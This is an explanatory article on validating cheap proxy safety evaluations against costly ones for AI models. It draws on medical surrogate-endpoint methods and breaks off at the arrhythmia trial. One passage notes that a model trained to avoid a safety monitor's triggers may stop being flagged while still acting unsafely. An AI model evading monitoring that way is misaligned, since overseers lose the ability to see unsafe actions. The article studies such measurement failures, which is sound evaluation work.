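# Using rankings from cheap proxy evaluations to improve estimates from costly safety evaluations

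## What can a cheap evaluation say about a costly one?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous, or tends to. Some of these tests take minutes and cost a few dollars. Others need a laboratory, a team of specialists or days of computing, so developers and governments run them on a handful of models and get noisy results. One way to economise is to run a cheap test on every model and use its results to learn about the costly one. The cheap test is called the proxy evaluation, and the costly test, whose result people want, is called the target evaluation. Medicine similarly uses a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, in place of an outcome, such as stroke, that takes years to observe.

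Two tests rarely share a scale. A model that misbehaves on 2% of written prompts may misbehave on 20% of long tasks. The models may still rank in the same order, so that those that do worse on the proxy also do worse on the target. How useful this ranking is on its own depends on what the evaluator wants to do with it.

### Where the cost comes from

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists three ways to evaluate misuse risks such as weapons and cyberattacks: automated assessments, expert red teaming and human uplift trials. Automated assessments are usually the cheap ones, but not when the model has to work as an agent, taking many steps with tools, instead of answering questions.

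A human uplift trial measures how much AI help improves people's performance at a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 participants who had minimal laboratory experience. All of them had the internet, and half also had large language models (LLMs). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 a participant, according to METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

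Despite its cost, the study gave a rather imprecise answer. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI help cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The obvious proxy for such a trial is a set of biology questions. Writing one can be expensive (METR estimates $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading sets), but running an existing set on the next model costs little. Here the proxy's level misled people. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The laboratory trial then found no significant effect, which surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts. We can't tell from the trial whether the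 questions put the models in the right *order*, because participants could switch freely among models from three companies, which left one pooled result and no ranking to check.

The same trial also yielded a narrower proxy, choosing the right DNA fragments from a list, which needs no laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined this step in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). The original coding counted 56 participants in the LLM group as getting it right. Based on the fragments and method participants used at the bench, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of those did. An evaluator can test a new model on a step like this using a computer, and they report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes of 2025.

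Expert red teaming takes the time of specialists inside and outside the company, who try to draw harmful outputs from a model before release. A less expensive proxy is a fixed list of hostile prompts with automatic scoring, often by refusal rate, the share of prompts that the model declines. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks defined in advance and 79% reduce results to pass or fail rates. But red teaming is itself something of a proxy, so it can be the target in one comparison and the proxy in another. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), the exercise ends once harmful content appears, and reports rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could manage with a search engine.

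Long agent runs are expensive because every step calls the model again. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 prices for a single pass over each of several software benchmarks. These benchmarks test capabilities, but costs add up the same way in safety tests. One pass over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, cost between $715 and $935 depending on the model, and the most expensive pass in the paper's table cost $2,270. For open-ended, real-world tasks, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) found reported costs from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to difficulty.

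Few models take the hardest tests. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without deliberately planting a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for only three models, all from OpenAI. Two broke in on every completed run, and the third never did.

Either a shortened run or a set of short questions can serve as a proxy for a full agent run. Shi and colleagues train classifiers on other agents' past runs and halt a new run as soon as its outcome looks predictable. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) selects about a hundred items from existing question sets and predicts agent scores from them. It estimates that one SWE-bench Verified task costs $1.19 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that a typical short question costs about a cent.

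### Episodes, models and interventions

Suppose somebody reports that a proxy and a target "go together". That could mean at least three things, depending on the unit.

- **Episodes within a model.** An episode is one run of one model on one task. Do the episodes that look bad on the proxy end badly on the target?
- **Models within a panel.** The panel is the set of models that have taken both evaluations. Do models with worse proxy scores have worse target scores?
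- **Interventions that change a model**, such as a round of safety training. When the intervention moves the proxy score, does the target score move too?

A cheap evaluation can rank agents in nearly the same order as a costly one even when it scores some episodes wrongly. On SWE-bench Verified, Shi and colleagues halted about 35% of runs early and predicted outcomes with 95% accuracy. Only three of the 16 agents changed rank, each by one place, because errors in both directions partly cancel in an average.

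A cheap evaluation's errors need not cancel when models are compared. Suppose an automatic monitor flags suspicious episodes. The first model acts unsafely in 10 episodes out of 100, and the monitor flags all 10, plus half of the 90 safe ones because this model's writing style triggers it, for a total of 55 flags. The second model acts unsafely in 30 episodes out of 100, and the monitor flags exactly those 30. Within each model, a flag is evidence that an episode is unsafe, but ranking the models by number of flags puts the safer one last. Conversely, flags could fall at random within every model and still be more frequent in the models that fail more.

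A panel tells us even less about the effects of interventions, because it compares models that differ in size, training data and developer all at once, whereas an intervention changes one thing in one model. Even a strong association across a large panel does not show whether an intervention that lowers the proxy score will also reduce harm. If a developer trains a model to avoid whatever sets off the monitor, the monitor may stop flagging the model even though it still takes unsafe actions. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, compare training against a badly chosen test to "teaching to the test" in schools.

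### Right order, wrong numbers

The example that follows uses five imaginary models. Each model's true unsafe-action rate is the share of episodes that would contain an unsafe action if an evaluator ran the costly test forever. The evaluator can run only twenty episodes per model. Two proxies each rank the models from safest (1) to least safe (5).

| Model | True rate | Failures in 20 episodes | Observed rate | Better proxy's rank | Worse proxy's rank |
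|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 2 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.16 | 5 | 0.25 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 0.22 | 3 | 0.15 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.32 | 8 | 0.40 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 0.38 | 6 | 0.30 | 5 | 4 |

Rank association is the degree to which two measures put the same units in the same order. Spearman's coefficient works from the differences in rank. With n models, no ties, and d for the gap between a model's two ranks, it is

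ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Kendall's coefficient is the difference between the number of pairs that both measures put in the same order and the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. Both coefficients run from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical order).

Against the true rates, the better proxy scores 1 on both Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients. The worse proxy puts B three places too low in the safety ranking and C, D and E each one place too high, so Σd² is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12 and Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. It gets three of the ten pairs wrong (B against C, D and E), so Kendall's coefficient is (7 − 3)/10, also 0.4. The two coefficients usually differ and match here by coincidence. Kendall's is easier to interpret, since 0.4 means that the proxy orders 70% of pairs correctly.

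The evaluator never sees the true rates. Against the observed rates, Spearman's coefficient is 0.8 for the better proxy and 0.6 for the worse one. Noise in the observed rates therefore makes the better proxy's perfect ranking look imperfect and the worse proxy's mediocre ranking look better than it is. Also, with only five models, 8 of the 120 possible orderings give a coefficient of 0.8 or more, so a random ordering would do so about one time in fifteen.

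Both rank coefficients depend only on the order of the scores, not their size. Suppose the better proxy is a list of written prompts, on which the models misbehave at rates of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09. These rates put the models in the correct order, but each is far below the target value. The proxy is therefore poorly calibrated, where calibration means that the target values predicted from a proxy agree with those observed, in level as well as order. Squaring the proxy scores or multiplying them by ten would leave both coefficients at exactly 1.

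The usual measure of an estimate's error is its mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth. It equals the bias squared plus the variance. Bias is the difference between the estimate's average over many repetitions and the truth. Variance measures the estimate's noise and is its average squared distance from its own average.

The twenty-episode test has no bias if the episodes are independent and fair samples of the target. Its variance is high, at p(1 − p)/20 for a model with true rate p. For D this is 0.32 × 0.68/20, or about 0.011, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.10. An observed rate of 0.40 is therefore an ordinary result for a model whose true rate is 0.32. Halving that standard deviation would take eighty episodes. An evaluator can run thousands of the written prompts and get almost no variance, but running more of them doesn't reduce their bias.

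The observed rates in the table have an average squared error of 0.0052 over the five models. Using the prompt scores directly as estimates of the target rates would give an average squared error of 0.0435, more than eight times as large, even though the scores rank the models perfectly. Assigning every model the true average rate of 0.232 would do better than the prompt scores, with an error of 0.0116, without ranking the models at all.

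Real scores can mislead about level in the same way. Yu and colleagues give refusal rates for the model Claude 3 Haiku of 97.8% on self-harm prompts and 84.8% on sexual content, which look fairly close. They propose multiplying the share of prompts not refused by how often real users make such requests. On their inputs that gives roughly one exposure in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (Their table prints a smaller figure for sexual content, 0.0012, but the inputs multiply to 0.009.)

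Whether this matters depends on the question. The order of models B and D is enough to tell which is safer, but checking whether D's unsafe-action rate is below 10% requires an estimate of the rate itself, which ranking D against other models can't provide. Song and colleagues treat the two problems separately, fitting one predictor for a model's score and another for which of two models is stronger, and judging the predictors by different measures.

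### Replacing, sharpening, choosing

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that validity depends on both the test and the claim it is used to support. The same proxy can therefore be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another.

**Replacing** the target evaluation demands the most of a proxy. The evaluator skips the costly test and reports what the proxy predicts, as Shi and colleagues do for each run they halt. If the evaluator reports a rate, the proxy must be calibrated, and if the aim is to show that a safety fix worked, the proxy must also remain predictive under interventions. For uplift, METR suggests a compromise in which large trials are run perhaps twice a year and used to validate the benchmarks that companies run on each model in between. This assumes that a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, so a trial months later would come too late for a model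 whose weights anyone can download.

**Sharpening** keeps the costly results and uses the proxy to improve them. In the example, the twenty episodes make C look safer than B. If a trustworthy proxy ranks B as safer, there is reason to suspect noise and pull the two estimates towards each other. This adds some bias but reduces variance, and it uses only the proxy's ranking, not its scale. But the worse proxy ranks B last, and following it would push B's estimate up from 0.25, further from the true value of 0.16. Statisticians call it negative transfer when borrowing from another source makes an estimate worse than the target data alone would have.

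**Choosing** what to test is the least demanding use of a proxy. The proxy determines which models or tasks get the costly episodes, but the reported numbers still come from the target evaluation. A poor proxy wastes some of the budget and may leave a dangerous model untested, but it does not change the result for any model that takes the full test. The DNA-fragment step is perhaps best read this way. Models from 2026 avoid the old mistakes, which is a good reason to run another uplift trial with them. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that such a trial could find greater uplift, but only the trial can measure how much greater.

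## How does medicine decide whether a surrogate can replace an outcome?

Medical researchers have for decades replaced costly measurements with cheaper ones, called surrogate endpoints. About 60% of the new drugs and biologics that the US Food and Drug Administration approved over the past two decades relied on them, according to *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* (Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues, 2026). Statisticians first tried to validate surrogates by studying the patients in a single trial. They later compared many trials, because a surrogate that predicts which patients will do well may not predict which treatments work. Similarly, a proxy evaluation that predicts which episodes an AI system will handle safely may not predict which interventions make the system safer.

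### Prentice's criteria

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate for an outcome if testing whether a treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. The definition covers only whether the treatment has an effect, not how large the effect is. A measurement also qualifies only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare cholesterol drugs, which work differently.

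Checking the definition directly would take many trials, so Prentice derived conditions that researchers can check within one. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, set them out as four:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

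Most of the debate has been about the last condition, often called full capture. With T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment, it is

f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

In words, once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received does not improve our prediction of the outcome.

Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how hard full capture is to achieve. Researchers wanted to judge screening programmes by the number of advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. Full capture requires that women without an advanced diagnosis have the same risk of dying of breast cancer whether or not they were screened, so "advanced" must be broad enough to include nearly every dangerous tumour. The same must hold for women with an advanced diagnosis, which calls for a narrow definition limited to tumours so far along that earlier screening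 no longer matters.

Even a good surrogate can fail the criteria for lack of data. Buyse and colleagues analysed two ovarian cancer trials that added a third drug to chemotherapy, with time to progression as the surrogate for survival. The extra drug had a statistically significant effect on progression (p = 0.013) but not quite on survival (p = 0.079), so the surrogate failed, even though its correlation with survival among patients was 0.94. The criteria also require clear evidence of an effect on survival, and researchers who already have that evidence have little need for a surrogate.

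Full capture is harder still to establish, because researchers must show that an effect is absent, and a small trial may miss one that exists. Some statisticians therefore estimate how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate explains. If b is the treatment's effect on the outcome and r is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, the proportion explained is 1 − r/b. In the ovarian trials b was 0.149 and r was −0.051, which gives 1.34, or 134% of the effect. For advanced colorectal cancer, *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials* (Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues, 2002) reports a proportion of 0.51, but the 95% confidence interval, from −4.97 to 5.99, is too wide for the estimate to be useful.

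Passing the test would not prove that the treatment works through the surrogate either. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criteria leave out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Frailty, for instance, might speed up both progression and death. Treated and untreated patients who progressed at the same time could then differ in frailty, so comparing them would not be a fair test of the treatment.

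Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates, partly because the intervention in a large prevention trial had improved blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease.

### Patients and trials

Buyse and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail criteria with two measures of strength, both estimated from a meta-analysis, which combines several trials.

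**Individual-level association** is how strongly the surrogate and the outcome are associated among patients, after adjusting for the treatment and the trial. **Trial-level association** is how strongly a treatment's effect on the surrogate is associated with its effect on the outcome, across trials. A surrogate has **trial-level surrogacy** if its trial-level association is strong.

The trial-level analysis has two stages. The analyst first estimates two numbers in each trial i: the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and its effect on the outcome, βᵢ. The analyst then fits a line through these pairs, one point per trial:

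βᵢ = θ₀ + θ₁αᵢ + error.

The full model also uses the surrogate's average level in each trial's control group. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for. For a new trial with data only on the surrogate, the analyst puts the trial's αᵢ into the equation to get a predicted outcome effect with a margin of error. No single trial has to reach statistical significance, and the line does not have to pass through zero.

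Molenberghs and colleagues applied both measures to several diseases, including these three:

| Disease | Surrogate | Outcome | Individual-level R² | Trial-level R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced ovarian cancer | Progression-free survival | Overall survival | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Advanced colorectal cancer | Progression-free survival | Overall survival | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Macular degeneration | Vision at 6 months | Vision at 1 year | 0.48 | 0.69 |

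The ovarian data came from only four trials, too few to fit a line, so the researchers treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate unit. This gave 50 units with between 2 and 274 patients each. They tested the line by leaving out one unit at a time and predicting its result. For the largest unit, a Danish trial, they predicted a survival effect of 0.17 from the surrogate, and the survival data gave 0.14, each with a standard error of about 0.13.

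In macular degeneration, trial-level association is stronger than individual-level association, perhaps because errors in single eye tests partly average out over a group. *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) describes the opposite pattern in a set of trials. Patients whose tumours shrank lived significantly longer, but the treatments' effects on shrinkage were very poorly correlated with their effects on survival. So shrinkage was a poor basis for choosing between drugs, though it could help a doctor judge how a patient was doing.

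### How large an effect is enough?

A doctor can't tell from an R² of 0.7 whether a particular drug will help. *Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposes reporting a measure that is easier to interpret, the smallest treatment effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the outcome. The analyst draws a 95% prediction band around the fitted line and finds the surrogate effect beyond which the band no longer includes an outcome effect of zero.

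The 2008 colorectal analysis gives a worked case. Its effects are hazard ratios: the rate of an event under the new treatment divided by the rate under the old one, so that values below 1 favour the new treatment. Across ten trials in early disease, with 10,255 patients, the fitted line was

log HR for survival = 0.02 + 0.97 × log HR for disease-free survival.

A drug with a hazard ratio of 0.80 for recurrence or death would thus have a predicted hazard ratio of 0.82 for death. The surrogate threshold effect was 0.93, so a drug that cut the risk of recurrence or death by at least 7% would be expected to lengthen life. This assumes the drug's effect on recurrence or death is known exactly, but in a real trial the whole confidence interval for it would have to lie below 0.93.

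In advanced disease, the fitted line depended heavily on one trial of 150 patients with an unusually large benefit. With all ten trials, the correlation between effects was 0.99 and the threshold was 0.86. Without that trial, the correlation fell to 0.74 and the threshold moved to 0.77, so a new drug would need a considerably larger effect to meet it. Buyse and colleagues also fitted a line by a method less sensitive to outliers, and the slope dropped from 0.81 to 0.45. For a drug with a surrogate hazard ratio of 0.80, the steeper line predicts a hazard ratio for death of 0.86 and the flatter one predicts 0.94. Both lines rank any set of drugs in the same order but predict different sizes of benefit.

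This is why a surrogate threshold effect requires a fitted line as well as a ranking. If every treatment in the ten trials had been worse for survival by the same amount, every rank correlation would be unchanged, but some treatments that lengthened life would have shortened it instead. Buyse and colleagues used a rank correlation for the individual-level association (0.96 in early disease and 0.82 in advanced disease), but they needed the fitted line for the trial-level prediction.

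### The 2026 recommendations

The report by Bujkiewicz and colleagues comes from a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research. It is mainly for agencies that decide whether a health system should pay for a treatment. The task force ranks trial-level association as the strongest evidence for a surrogate, followed by individual-level association and then biological plausibility. It treats biological plausibility as necessary but not sufficient.

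It recommends estimating both kinds of association, ideally from the individual patient records of many randomised trials. The model should allow for estimation error in the effects on the surrogate and on the outcome, and for the correlation between those errors. The errors are correlated because both effects are estimated from the same patients. If healthier patients end up in the treatment group by chance, the treatment will look better on both measures, and across trials these chance imbalances can look like a real relationship between the two effects. An unweighted regression accounts for neither the errors nor their correlation, so Bujkiewicz and colleagues call it unsuitable. The usual weighted regression allows for error in the outcome effects but still treats the surrogate effects as exact.

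Medicine has no agreed threshold for accepting a surrogate. Germany's agency, IQWiG, sets a minimum for the lower confidence limit of the correlation. Technical guidance for NICE, the agency for England, suggests that such cut-offs may be unnecessary and that analysts should focus on predictions and their uncertainty. The colorectal results support the approach in the NICE guidance. In advanced disease, removing the one influential trial, which had 150 patients, reduces the lower confidence limit from 0.94 to 0.44, so whether a surrogate passes a cut-off could depend on that trial alone. A prediction interval at least shows how uncertain the predicted effect of a new drug is.

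Good trial-level evidence is rare. Few of the appraisals that the task force examined used it in their economic models, largely because not enough comparable trials had finished. When trials are scarce, the task force suggests Bayesian models that also use data from other drug classes or diseases, while allowing the relationship between surrogate and outcome to differ between them. These models need a fairly large number of trials from at least three such groups. An agency that relies on individual-level evidence alone is especially exposed to the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the outcome, yet worsens the outcome.

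### From drug trials to language models

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, by Schultzberg (2026) at Spotify, applies trial-level surrogacy to products built on language models. The outcome is user behaviour rather than safety, but the statistical problem is the same. When a team changes a prompt or swaps a model, it can run a cheap offline evaluation on stored tasks or a slower A/B test, which gives the changed version to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. Each past change corresponds to one clinical trial and provides a pair of numbers, its effect on the evaluation score and its effect on the user outcome.

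Teams usually validate an evaluation by checking whether an automatic judge agrees with human labels on single outputs, or whether a benchmark ranks models as people do. Schultzberg argues that neither check shows whether a *change* that raises the score will improve the outcome.

Prentice's criteria concern units within a single trial, and meeting them does not establish surrogacy at the trial level. Schultzberg proves that neither unit-level nor trial-level surrogacy implies the other, giving a counterexample for each direction.

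In the first, every change raises the surrogate by 1 or 2 units. It then moves the outcome by +1 or −1, entirely through the surrogate, with the sign determined by a separate coin flip. This is possible because the link between surrogate and outcome differs from one change to the next. Prentice's criteria hold exactly within any single change, but the size of a change's effect on the surrogate does not predict whether the outcome will improve or get worse.

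In the second example, each change raises the surrogate and the outcome by the same amount, so the effect on the surrogate now gives the effect on the outcome exactly. Full capture still fails because separate random noise affects each user's two measurements. A user's surrogate value is only a noisy sign of what the change did, so knowing whether the user received the change improves the prediction of that user's outcome.

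### Correcting for noise

A record of past changes contains estimated effects, not true ones, and noise makes the relationship between them look weaker than it is. If the errors in the two estimates are independent of each other, then in a large record

observed R² = (reliability of evaluation effects) × (reliability of outcome effects) × true R².

Reliability is the variance of the true effects divided by the variance of the estimated effects, which includes noise.

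Schultzberg's running example is a customer-support agent, with effects in percentage points. The true effects on the evaluation have a variance of 4 and noise adds 1, so the measured effects have a reliability of 4/5 = 0.8. The true effects on the rate of resolved cases have a variance of 0.09 and noise adds another 0.09, so the reliability of those measurements is 0.5. If the true squared correlation between the two sets of effects is 0.6, the team will observe about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and might discard a useful evaluation if it takes that figure at face value.

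A squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. Independent errors inflate the variances but do not change the covariance. In the example, the squared covariance is 0.216, so the observed squared correlation is 0.216/(5 × 0.18) = 0.24. The team can correct for the inflation by using the experiments' standard errors to calculate the average noise variance for each variable and subtracting it from the observed variance. The corrected squared correlation is 0.216/(4 × 0.09) = 0.6.

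The correction removes most of the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. Schultzberg simulated records of 200 changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both effects. On average, the uncorrected estimates of R² were too low by 0.37 and the corrected ones were too high by 0.03. The corrected estimates still had a typical error of 0.17.

The correction also depends on the errors being independent, which is a version of the ISPOR task force's concern about shared patients. When Schultzberg gave the two errors a correlation of 0.3, the corrected estimate averaged 0.86, while the true value was 0.60. The errors could be correlated if a team computed the evaluation score and the user outcome from the same sessions. Subtracting noise also doesn't correct for a biased judge. In one example, an automatic judge is three percentage points less likely to recognise a good answer when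 it comes from the new version, so a real gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25.

### Ship, test or kill

A team can use the corrected numbers to decide which changes need an A/B test. Under Schultzberg's rule, it releases a change without a test if there is at most a 10% chance that the true effect on the outcome is zero or negative. It drops the change if there is at most a 10% chance that the effect is positive. It tests all other changes. The team chooses the 10% threshold.

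In the support-agent example, the average effect of past changes is 0.5 points on the evaluation and 0.05 on the outcome. If effects follow a normal distribution, the predicted outcome effect after an observed evaluation change of x points is

m(x) = 0.05 + 0.093(x − 0.5).

The slope is the covariance, 0.465, divided by the total variance of the evaluation effects, 5. True outcome effects scatter around the predicted effects with a standard deviation of 0.216. To keep the risk at 10%, the prediction must be 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277, which happens at x = 2.94. The same calculation below zero gives −3.02. The team therefore ships changes that gain at least 2.94 points (14% of changes), kills those that lose at least 3.02 (6%), and tests the rest (about 80%).

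The value 2.94 is a surrogate threshold effect, but it uses a 10% risk instead of the 95% band and includes the noise in the new evaluation. It depends strongly on the quality of the surrogate. The value would be 1.85 points if the true R² were 0.9, and 4.84 points if the true R² were 0.3.

Schultzberg tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested alternative headlines on its readers. The analysis used 183 headline changes, each from a separate randomised test. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. R² was only 0.023 even after correcting for noise, which was not the main problem because the reliabilities were 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks. The ship threshold was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain is 100, so all 183 changes went to an A/B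 test.

This result supports the rule's safety, because a weak surrogate led to more testing instead of bad releases. It is poor evidence about evaluations in general, because the judge rated how informative a headline was, and a headline can attract clicks by holding information back. The paper has no real case in which a change was released under the rule and a later test confirmed the benefit.

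### Where the analogy with trials is weak

AI developers can measure an intervention's effect on a cheap proxy more precisely than doctors can, because they can run the old and new versions of a model on the same tasks as often as the budget allows. But they lack a long list of comparable interventions with known results on the target evaluation.

Schultzberg simulated teams that estimated the rule from past changes and aimed to keep harmful or useless changes to 5% of those they shipped. The estimated rule exceeded this limit for 20% of teams with 100 past changes and 6% of teams with 400. METR estimated that one human uplift trial would cost $1.9 million, so a hundred would cost $190 million. An agent's pass over a software benchmark costs under $1,000, so a hundred before-and-after pairs would cost less than $200,000. It would be harder to find a hundred safety interventions similar enough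 for one line to fit them all.

A developer could copy the ovarian cancer study and split each intervention's results into smaller units, such as families of tasks. This would add data points but no new interventions. An earlier colorectal study used hospitals as units in two trials of interferon and found a very poor correlation between effects on progression and on survival, whereas the ten-trial analysis found a correlation of 0.99. Buyse and colleagues note that interferon had no overall effect on either measure, which left little variation to fit a line to. They recommend validating a surrogate on several treatments that differ in efficacy.

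A developer may also have run the costly evaluation only on fixes that already looked good on the proxy. This selection can make the noise correction badly wrong. In an example from Schultzberg, such selection makes a true R² of 0.6 appear to be 1.

Mixing different kinds of intervention creates a false relationship more directly. Suppose prompt edits tend to lower both the proxy and the target, while model swaps tend to raise both. Within each group, the size of the proxy effect might be unrelated to the target effect. In Schultzberg's version of this case, R² is zero within each group and 0.81 when the groups are pooled, because the proxy effect only indicates which group an intervention belongs to. Schultzberg describes validation across whole models as the extreme form of this mistake, since models differ much more than two versions of one product do.

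The method's strongest assumption is that past interventions and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that they are like random draws from the same population. This assumption is hard to justify in medicine too. The colorectal trials tested conventional chemotherapy, and Buyse and colleagues doubted whether their threshold would hold for antibody drugs, which work differently. Health agencies generally advise against carrying a surrogate over to new treatments or populations.

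Model generations change faster than drug classes, so by the time a developer has enough paired results, most of them may come from models that nobody uses any more. A safety-training method might also work differently on a more capable model, even if its effect on the proxy looks the same. The old data can be used to correct for noise but not for this difference, so the developer has to keep measuring target effects on new models, for instance by auditing a random share of the changes that the rule would have let through.

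## Can a proxy that ranks well still give the wrong direction of change?

If a round of safety training improves the score on a proxy that ranks models well, it hasn't necessarily improved the target result too.

### Two positive correlations and a negative one

The tempting conclusion treats correlation as transitive, like "taller than". Castro Sotos, Vanhoof and colleagues (2009), in *The Transitivity Misconception of Pearson's Correlation Coefficient*, give the limits that apply instead. Let r₁ be the correlation between the intervention (1 for units that received it, 0 for the rest) and the proxy, and let r₂ be the correlation between the proxy and the target. The correlation between the intervention and the target then lies within

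r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If both correlations are 0.6, this is 0.36 ± 0.64, so the third can be anything from −0.28 to 1.

To see how −0.28 can arise, put all three variables on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that

target = 1.2 × proxy − intervention.

One unit of intervention raises the proxy by 0.6, which raises the target by 0.72, but it also directly lowers the target by 1. The net effect on the target is −0.28, even though the proxy's correlation with the target is still 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6.

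Suppose a proxy correlates positively with both the intervention and the target. The intervention is then certain to correlate positively with the target only if r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1, where r₁ and r₂ are the proxy's two correlations. If they are equal, each must exceed 0.707. If the proxy's correlation with the target is 0.9, its correlation with the intervention must be at least 0.44. In an experiment that treats half the units, the intervention would have to move the average proxy score by almost one within-group standard deviation to reach 0.44. The same limits hold for Spearman's coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation calculated on ranks.

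Castro Sotos and colleagues cite real data on films. Longer films had better ratings (correlation 0.32) and later films were longer (0.51), but later films had worse ratings (−0.15). The researchers also tested 279 university students taking introductory statistics, and 49% wrongly inferred that a third correlation had to be positive or even strong.

The students' intuition is right on average. *When is correlation transitive?* proves that if the variables are otherwise random, the expected third correlation is the product of the other two, here 0.36. A better proxy score is therefore some evidence of a better target result. But developers don't pick interventions at random, and may pick one because it improves the proxy score.

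The rule about squares also requires all three correlations to come from the same population, including treated models, so a panel of models that never received the intervention can't provide them. Suppose the target score equals the proxy score in every untreated model and is two points lower in every treated model. The proxy then ranks the models perfectly within each group, but if treatment raises the proxy by one point, the target falls by one point.

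### Better proxy, worse outcome

A case like this, in which results on a good proxy improve but the outcome gets worse, is called a surrogate paradox. In the next example, the treatment is a round of safety training, a good proxy result is passing a short written check, and a good outcome is a long agent run without an unsafe action.

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a good proxy result | 0.5 | 0.7 |
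| Good outcomes when the proxy result is good | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Good outcomes when the proxy result is bad | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Good outcomes overall | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The overall chances of a safe run are 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 and 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. For both versions of the model, passing the check is associated with a 40-percentage-point higher chance of a safe run, so an evaluator who validated the check on either version would find it useful.

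If the training had only raised the pass rate, the share of safe runs would have risen by 8 points, to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. But it also made runs 20 points less likely to be safe, whether or not they passed the proxy, so the share fell by 12 points instead. The training would have had to raise the pass rate from 50% to 100% to keep the share of safe runs unchanged.

A treatment can also do harm even when it affects the outcome only through the proxy. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives an invented example of a drug for irregular heartbeat. For 70% of patients, correcting the rhythm hardly matters, since 99% do well with a corrected rhythm and 98% do well without one. The drug raises these patients' chance of a corrected rhythm from 2% to 99%. For the other 30%, correction is vital, since 98% do well with it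 and none do well without it. The drug lowers their chance of a corrected rhythm from 98% to 79%.

Overall, the drug raises the share of patients with a corrected rhythm by 62 percentage points, and correcting the rhythm raises the chance of a good outcome by 30 points on average. Yet the drug lowers the share of patients with good outcomes by 5 points. A safety fix could fail in the same way if it improved proxy results mostly on tasks where harm was unlikely and worsened them on the few dangerous tasks.

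### The arrhythmia trial

The best-known medical case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent premature heartbeats, which are a risk factor for sudden death. Several drugs suppress these beats, and the trial tested whether suppressing them would save lives.

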